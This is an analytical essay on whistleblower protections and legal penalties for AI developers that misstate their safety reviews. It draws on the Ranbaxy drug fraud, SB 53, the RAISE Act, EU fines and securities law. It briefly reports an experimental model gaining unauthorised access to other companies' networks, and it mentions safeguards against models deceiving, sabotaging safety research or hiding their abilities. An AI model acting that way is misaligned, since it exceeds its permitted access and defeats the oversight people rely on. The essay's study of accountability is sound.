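Dinesh Thakur became a whistleblower after his employer asked him to look for fraud. He was an engineer who managed research information at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker. Eban (2013) reconstructed the case in *Dirty medicine*, a Fortune article based on more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with current and former staff.

In August 2004 Thakur's boss, Rajinder Kumar, showed him a letter from the World Health Organization. Its inspectors had visited Vimta, a laboratory that tested AIDS drugs for Ranbaxy, and found identical results for different patients. Another executive had told Kumar that the problem went well beyond Vimta. Kumar asked Thakur to check all of Ranbaxy.

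Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and had them compare Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators there. After ten days, they had enough for a preliminary report. Of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000, Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight. Thakur's team also heard that officials had forged and backdated a written procedure, then left it overnight in a steam room to make the paper look old.

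Later that year, Kumar presented 24 slides to a committee of the board. According to the slides, more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs". He proposed withdrawing the drugs, repeating the tests and telling regulators. The room was silent, and he resigned within two days. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had to ask for documents to learn what a safety panel had approved, Ranbaxy's directors were shown the evidence, but they did not back Kumar.

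With Kumar gone, Thakur had no protector. Internal auditors spent ten weeks in his department, and the company then accused him of looking at pornography at work. Thakur says the company's computer staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

That August he wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name and in deliberately broken English, and nobody replied. He got a conference call with FDA officials after appealing directly to the head of the agency. Ten days later, the FDA announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug, this one for children. An official told him that the agency had made the decision before he got in touch and could reverse it only with proof of fraud.

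But the FDA had taken Thakur seriously. Its inspectors had passed Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in December 2004. When they returned in February 2006 with Thakur's information, they found that staff routinely threw away raw data and kept drug samples in the test chambers without logbooks to identify them. The FDA had given the company almost three months' notice of this visit, and Thakur had warned that senior managers were at the plants producing documents. The plant may have changed between the two inspections, so comparing them doesn't cleanly show how much the tip helped. Still, knowing where to look helps an inspector a great deal during a five-day visit.

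Armed federal agents searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters in February 2007. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 of the company's drugs. The FDA had approved 11 of them after it first heard from Thakur. The case ended on 13 May 2013, nearly eight years after his first emails.

Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven federal charges. Four were for knowingly making material false statements to the FDA, according to the law firm Skadden's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013). Among other things, the company admitted giving the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show how long a drug stays usable (Gaffney, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*, 2013). The plea concerned certain drugs from two Indian plants. The wider findings about 40 countries come from the company's internal documents and Eban's interviews, and no court tested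 them. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's $231.8 million share of the civil settlement.

He can't have come forward for the award, because he didn't learn that the law offered one until March 2007, when he had already been helping the FDA for well over a year. The prospect of it may have made the remaining six years easier to bear, since from then on he had a lawyer and a stake in the result.

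Other insiders had noticed the fraud. Kathy Spreen, a senior doctor in Ranbaxy's US office, grew suspicious when test data for the company's drugs perfectly matched the data for the brand-name versions. She asked for the underlying data and got only excuses. She resigned in June 2005 after more than a year of trying to persuade executives to follow the rules.

### How much insiders uncover

Research on corporate fraud suggests that insiders often expose what official watchdogs miss, so Ranbaxy may not be unusual. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

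In health care, where the government is a major customer and insiders can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap fits the idea that money encourages people to report, though health care differs from other industries in many ways. Employees might need that encouragement because, in 82% of the study's cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties.

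Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 fraud cases in a 2024 survey of investigations by members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Just over half of the tips came from employees. Most of the cases involved people stealing from or cheating their own employers, and employees may be more willing to report a colleague who steals from the company than a manager who lies on its behalf.

*The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, credits whistleblowers with nearly $53 billion, or around 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023. The firm represents whistleblowers, and the figure covers only the kind of fraud for which the law pays them to sue.

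These figures all exclude undiscovered fraud, so they show who caught the known cases but not what share of all fraud is caught by insiders.

Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) compared companies whose employees had filed whistleblower complaints with the Department of Labor to similar companies that had no complaints. Financial misreporting fell more afterwards at the companies with complaints, and the difference lasted at least two years. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when misconduct is at its worst.

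*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, tests the common worry that cash awards attract worthless claims. It uses federal appeals court rulings that changed how much insiders in some parts of the country could expect to gain from a False Claims Act suit. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer Justice Department investigations. The department also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlement. Those shares should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted bad claims. This is the best of the four studies for judging awards because the change in incentives came from the courts rather than from the whistleblowers' own choices.

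### The rise in NRC retaliation cases

The NRC opened 11 investigations into alleged retaliation in fiscal 2021, then 10, 16, 19 and finally 23 in fiscal 2025. The number more than doubled while cases of all kinds rose by 38%, from 65 to 90, and the agency gives no explanation.

The number of complaints may have risen because nuclear companies are punishing more people who speak up. It may also have risen because workers became more willing to complain, which would suggest more trust in the channel, or because the NRC began accepting more complaints for investigation.

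Older data give some support to a fourth reading, that the figures are mostly returning to normal. In the five years to September 2019, investigators closed about 20 retaliation cases a year at power and research reactors alone. Compared with that, the low numbers of 2021 and 2022, during or just after the pandemic, look more unusual than the 23 cases in 2025. Substantiation rates, which the NRC no longer publishes, would help distinguish between these readings.

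The older figures also suggest that protection may be weak, because investigators substantiated very few of those cases. Many of the workers may have been wrong about why their employers acted, but a colleague deciding whether to report something will still notice the low success rate.

### What California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the first US law with protections designed for AI insiders. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

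Under SB 53, employees can report a breach of the act or a catastrophic risk. Any employee may report a breach, because California's general whistleblower law already protects people who report illegal conduct. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, a breach includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach occurred.

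Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. The text on FindLaw protects such reports only when they come from "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include certain thefts of a model's weights and losses of control that injure someone. The definition of covered employees might include anyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. It excludes contractors. Early drafts were broader, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

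The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack of any size would not count if a person directed it. An engineer could not know whether the law protected her without estimating the death toll of something that has never happened.

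Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. The company must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and every quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report (FindLaw). At OpenAI, Tasha McCauley heard about the GPT-4 test in India when someone mentioned it to her after a meeting. The directors could have learned about it through a channel like this instead.

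If a company punishes an employee who made a report, the employee must show that the report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is tiny for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

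One such dispute has reached court, though it began before SB 53 took effect. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued for retaliation under California law. He alleges that his supervisor resisted safety measures for the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Kim's lawyers wrote that the neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. That wording probably reflects the older law, which protects people who report illegality but not those who report only danger.

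### The federal bill

No federal law yet protects AI whistleblowers specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill's page on the tracking site Legisletter, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considered the amendment the whistleblower bill's best chance of reaching a vote.

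The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager. Someone who proved retaliation would get their job back, with double the lost pay and compensation for other losses. The bill offers no cash awards for reporting.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of three things: a security weakness that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, a violation of federal law connected with AI, and a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, even one that threatens fewer than 50 people. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that an insider would have to prove both that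 the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response.

They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law and to protect outside evaluators whom the developer does not pay. Another proposal is to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. Nuclear workers already have that protection, and it would help an engineer whose manager tells her to sign off on a review that never took place.

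Congress could weaken the state protections at the same time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a coalition letter that opposed giving up state laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection, because insiders would then have fewer violations to report. This objection is strong for safety reviews because the duty to follow a published framework currently comes from state law.

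### Europe and the developers' own policies

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. Insiders can report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox would have helped Thakur, whose first anonymous emails were too vague for regulators to act on. The EU's legal protection against retaliation was not due to cover reports of AI Act breaches until August 2026, so anonymity was an insider's main defence for the first months.

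Some developers have made promises of their own. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, which would include skipping a required review. But companies can change these policies, and they usually decide for themselves whether they have complied.

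### OpenAI's exit agreements

A contract can silence people whom the law would protect. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Whistleblowers then complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that these made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. The complaint's account of the old terms is still an allegation.

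A company violates the SEC's Rule 21F-17 if it uses an agreement to impede reports to the agency, even if it never enforces the agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, and one penalty reached $18 million. The NRC's 10 CFR 50.7 likewise bans agreements that discourage nuclear workers from reporting.

The federal AI bill is weaker here because it would void contract terms that take away an insider's rights but would not punish the company for writing them. Many employees would never find out that the terms were void. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them. They also want Congress to state that taking back equity counts as retaliation. AI companies often pay staff largely in shares that are hard to sell without the company's help,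 so the threat of losing equity may be more frightening than dismissal.

### An employee who knows only that a review was skipped

Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model without a required safety review. She has seen no test results and doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. Whether the law protects her depends mostly on where the requirement came from and what the company has said about it.

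| What the engineer can report | California law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer skipped a review that its published framework required | Protected | Probably not protected |
| The developer skipped a review that only an internal policy required | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| A large developer falsely told the public that it had done a review for catastrophic risks | Protected | Protected only if the statement also broke federal law |
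| An executive lied about the review, but only to the directors | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| The company knowingly lied about the review to a federal agency | Protected | Protected |

These answers are interpretations of the legal texts, and no court has yet ruled on such a case. They assume that she reasonably believes what she reports and that she reports it to an authority the law names.

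The engineer can't rely on the provisions about danger, because a missing review doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Rosie Campbell objected mainly to the precedent set by the GPT-4 test in India, and neither SB 53's catastrophic risk standard nor the federal bill's danger standard covers that concern. A duty to follow the published framework does cover it, because the company breaches that duty as soon as it skips the review.

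The internal-policy row leaves a large gap. If a developer promises little in its published framework and keeps its detailed review rules private, an employee who reports a breach of those rules may have no protection. Nuclear law closes part of this gap for misconduct, because the Deliberate Misconduct Rule also covers knowing breaches of a company's own procedures. California could similarly protect any report that a developer bypassed a safety procedure, whether or not the procedure was published.

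Telling an outside director is also risky. SB 53 protects reports to people with authority over the employee, and it's unclear whether that includes a single director who meets the company a few times a year. The anonymous channel is safer if the company is large enough that the law requires one and the employee is allowed to use it, because the directors should see the report within three months.

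### False tips, secrets and small teams

Some tips will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. An investigation takes up a company's time, and a baseless accusation may harm its managers. But a tip about review status is unusually easy to check. An investigator can ask for the dated approval and the name of the model version, then speak to the people who signed. A company with good records could clear itself in a day. The authorities also don't need to trust the informant. The FDA used Thakur's information to decide what to inspect and relied on what its inspectors found.

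Cash awards may tempt people to exaggerate, but an insider gets paid only if the authorities recover money. A more serious problem is that someone hoping for a large award might wait while the fraud grows. The law can discourage waiting by rewarding early reports, and companies can by giving employees a channel they trust.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep model weights and research methods secret, and a whistleblower who copies thousands of files could do real harm. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* identifies this as one of the main trade-offs in designing whistleblower laws. The conflict is small when an engineer reports a skipped review, because she needs to give only the model's name, the release date and the names of the people who should have approved it, none of which would help a competitor build anything. SB 53 and the federal bill direct reports to authorities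 and managers, and neither expressly protects someone who goes to the press. That limits leaks, but it leaves an insider with few options if the authorities ignore her, as they at first ignored Thakur. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

Anonymous reporting gives the least protection on small teams, such as when only four people knew that a review had not happened. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who used the internal channel, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them from trying. Leaving out identifying details is a poor solution because a tip is often less believable without them.

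Developers could make the source less obvious by letting more people see whether a review took place. If every engineer could look up a model's review status in an internal register, hundreds of people might have noticed a missing entry. Regulators could also request review records at random, so that a request prompted by a tip looked like any other. For people whose identity does come out, Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts should presume retaliation if a company punishes them within 90 days of a report, unless the company proves otherwise.

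## What the law now punishes at AI developers

A tip about a skipped review can lead to a penalty only if the developer broke a law by skipping it or by lying about it. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is the first US law to deal specifically with what AI developers say about their own safety reviews. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors also apply, and some carry much larger penalties.

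### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects insiders who report wrongdoing, but its main duties fall on the companies. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe what is in effect a safety review, in which the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally.

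The act lets a large developer decide what to promise in its framework and doesn't prescribe any test, pass mark or approving body. But the developer breaks the law if it fails to keep those promises, even if it says nothing false about what it did. A developer that promised only to "consider safety as appropriate" could hardly break that promise, so the act gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

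A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act has no express rule on whether the developer may rely on the change before publishing it. If it may, a developer could drop a required review just before a release and tell the public a month later.

The act separately bars every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

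This exception protects a company's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A spokesman who sincerely believes that a model passed its review, but never asked anyone, might meet only the first condition. California can therefore punish a company for a careless falsehood, whereas the nuclear Deliberate Misconduct Rule punishes an individual only for a knowing one. The exception covers only statements, so under the act's wording, a company that skipped a promised review can't escape liability for skipping it by showing that everyone honestly thought it had happened.

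When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer that skipped a review can disclose the gap, which is embarrassing, or break the law by publishing an incomplete report or lying.

The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer might argue that a trial like Microsoft's 2022 test in India was an evaluation. That would be a strained description of ordinary people using a search engine, but no court has yet decided what separates evaluation from deployment.

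Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under these provisions. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but faces no fine under it. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company repeats the same false claim in a safety report, a blog post and a letter to the state, a court might count one violation or three.

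Amendments to the bill lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

California's SB 53 does little to preserve the evidence an investigator would need. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the act has no general requirement to keep the test logs, approval records or model versions behind the company's claims. Drug companies, by contrast, must keep complete data from every test of a batch.

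### New York's RAISE Act

New York has largely copied California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, with the same exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists a ban on false or misleading statements among the duties of all frontier developers, large or small.

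New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. The March amendments cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

The statute also has a section on rulemaking authority (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). If that authority extends far enough, officials might use it to specify what a developer must record about each review. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

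### Fines under the EU AI Act

The European Union can impose much larger fines, but for a narrower set of false statements. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request from the Commission. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

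A false press release doesn't fall under that ground, because the Commission didn't ask for it. The Commission could still fine the company if it skipped its safety review. Providers of the most capable models have a duty to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and skipping a review may breach that duty, whatever the company told the public. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing it access to a model.

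Article 99 sets a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for misleading replies to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. Claims about a general-purpose model would more often go to the Commission. The Commission could not fine the makers of such models until 2 August 2026, so it has had little time to build a case.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump on what his administration calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House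 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a set that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team |
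| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is complying |

The accord is not legally binding, so a company that breaks its promise to hire an auditor by New Year's Day will not have broken the law. The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, as Stan points out, and companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

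Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. If a large developer copies them into its published framework, California can penalise it for breaking them. A company that falsely advertises that an outside auditor has checked its models risks a consumer-protection case. An official who knowingly lies to the task force about meeting a deadline could face prosecution under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general law on false statements to the government.

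### What customers hear

Consumer-protection law has long covered false claims about products, including false claims that a product passed a test. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material to their choices, but it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

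The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Its AI cases have mostly concerned claims about what products can do. DoNotPay, for example, agreed to pay $193,000 over claims about its "robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested the product's work against a human lawyer's. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that falsely told customers a safety review had taken place.

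States also have their own laws against deceptive trade practices. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, partly for deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation. The suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived Floridians about ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state still has to prove these allegations. They concern harm to ordinary users, including children, and so cover much more than the catastrophic risks in SB 53.

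### What investors hear

Securities law applies to private companies as well as listed ones. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 bans untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with the sale of any security. A developer therefore risks liability if it falsely tells a venture fund that every model has passed its safety review, and the review matters to the investment. The SEC or the investor must prove that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless.

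The standard becomes stricter when a company sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable to investors for a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, even if nobody at the company knew it was false. Directors and the executives who sign are personally liable too, unless they show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Section 12 covers false prospectuses and oral pitches, including those a company makes to large investors to test their interest before the offering.

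An opinion can also mislead investors. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had said it believed its contracts were legal, and the Supreme Court held that investors may take such a statement to imply some reasonable inquiry. If a developer writes in its registration statement that it believes it follows its safety framework, but nobody has checked, it may be liable even if the belief is honest. The usual legal safe harbor for forecasts would not protect a promise in an initial public offering to review all future models, because Congress excluded those offerings from it.

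These rules have become more important to AI developers as they prepare to sell shares. In June 2026, OpenAI filed for what *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) called a trillion-dollar offering. Until then, the SEC's best-known cases over false AI claims were small. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, and neither case involved a safety review.

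### Lies to the board, individual executives and vague claims

Altman's critics say he misled directors and colleagues at his own company, and none of these laws was designed for that kind of conduct. The answers below are interpretations of the statutes, and most have not been tested in court.

| Law | Does it reach a lie told only to directors or staff? | Can it punish an executive personally? | Does it reach a vague or half-true claim? |
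|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not | No | If misleading and material |
| EU AI Act, misleading information | No | No | If incomplete or misleading |
| Consumer protection | No | Yes, for taking part in or controlling the deception | If it would mislead a reasonable customer |
| Securities law | Only if investors then receive a false statement | Yes | Half-truths yes, general optimism rarely |
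| White House accord | No | No | No |

It is unclear whether SB 53 covers a chief executive's lies to the board. The act bans false statements by the developer without specifying who must hear them, so a lawyer could argue that the ban includes a chief executive's false report to the directors. But the developer is also the party that the executive has misled, and a court would probably find it odd to fine a company for being lied to. The nuclear rule avoids this problem by covering what individuals tell their employer.

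California could still punish the company for what follows from the lie. If the directors allow a release because they wrongly think a panel has approved it, the company may have broken its framework. If the company then publishes a summary describing the approval, that summary is also false, though the company may argue that it reasonably relied on its chief executive. In both cases the state would fine the company, not the chief executive.

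If an executive falsely tells the board that a model passed its safety review, and the directors sign a registration statement that repeats the claim, the company is liable under Section 11 of the Securities Act even though the directors believed it. The directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated, which gives them a reason to ask for the approval documents, as Helen Toner did.

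If the lie is told only inside the company, the remedies come from company law. Officers of a Delaware corporation such as OpenAI owe it duties of loyalty and care, and an officer who deliberately misleads the board may have to compensate the company. The company or its shareholders would have to bring that case. The directors can also dismiss the executive, but that may achieve little if the staff and investors want the executive back, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

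Vague claims are harder to punish. Courts usually dismiss general praise such as "We take safety extremely seriously" because reasonable people don't rely on it, and "Our models undergo extensive safety testing" might be true of nearly any developer. "This model completed our review before release" is specific enough to be false, so a company that wants to avoid liability has good reason to say less. SB 53 counters this by requiring summaries of assessments and results, but the summaries can be short, and the company doesn't have to name the version tested or the date of approval.

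### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

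OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. A spokesperson said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

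OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

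The parties disagree about what OpenAI's framework required, and nobody alleges that OpenAI invented a review. That makes the dispute a hard first case for a law about honesty. A court could find that OpenAI misread its framework and so failed to comply with it, but that its statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith. The $1 million maximum applies whether a developer fails to comply with its framework or makes false statements about its compliance.

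The Midas Project is right about the timing, because outsiders can hardly hold a company to a safety rule if the company can decide what the rule means in the same document that announces a release. OpenAI may still have the better reading of the original text, and a court would need to look at that text and at how staff interpreted it before February. Emails from before the release would be much better evidence of how staff interpreted the rule than an explanation written for the release.

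The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since.

### Investigations so far

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office also had some influence over OpenAI from negotiations over the company's October 2025 restructuring, in which Bonta said he had secured concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

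California Attorney General Bonta's best-known investigation concerns a July 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks, including those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August, accusing the company of a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

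*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack. One reason is that, under the law's definitions, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone is hurt or killed. The ban on false statements has no such condition, so if OpenAI had made a materially false claim about how it controlled catastrophic risks from the model involved in the hack, California could act even though nobody was injured.

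Other investigations are broader. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covered documents on advertising, health data, minors and internal company policies, among other subjects, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). By the end of September, the FTC was also reported to be stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

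None of these investigations has yet produced a public finding that a developer lied about a safety review. They could still uncover such a lie, because investigators can subpoena approvals and emails that no published report contains. An investigator who asks how a model escaped will probably also ask who had cleared it for use.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. For a company deciding whether to lie about a review, the punishment deters only if

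*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the lie and impose the penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from lying.

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model early instead of waiting for its safety review. That assumption is reasonable, since $50 million is about five weeks of sales for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than a day's sales. Even if California were certain to catch the company lying about the review, the company would keep $49 million.

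The table shows how likely detection would have to be for other penalties to outweigh the same gain. It counts one euro as one dollar and uses the maximum penalty in each case.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not enough at 100% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Not enough at 100% |
| SB 53, cap in the earlier bill | $10 million | Not enough at 100% |
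| EU, 3% of an assumed $20 billion turnover | $600 million | More than 8.3% |
| Section 11, assumed 5% fall on $50 billion of shares sold | $2.5 billion | More than 2% |

The cut from $10 million to $1 million makes no difference in this example because both fines are too low to deter lying. It would matter if lying gained the company only $5 million. A $10 million fine would then deter it if the chance of detection were above one half, but a $1 million fine would not, even if detection were certain.

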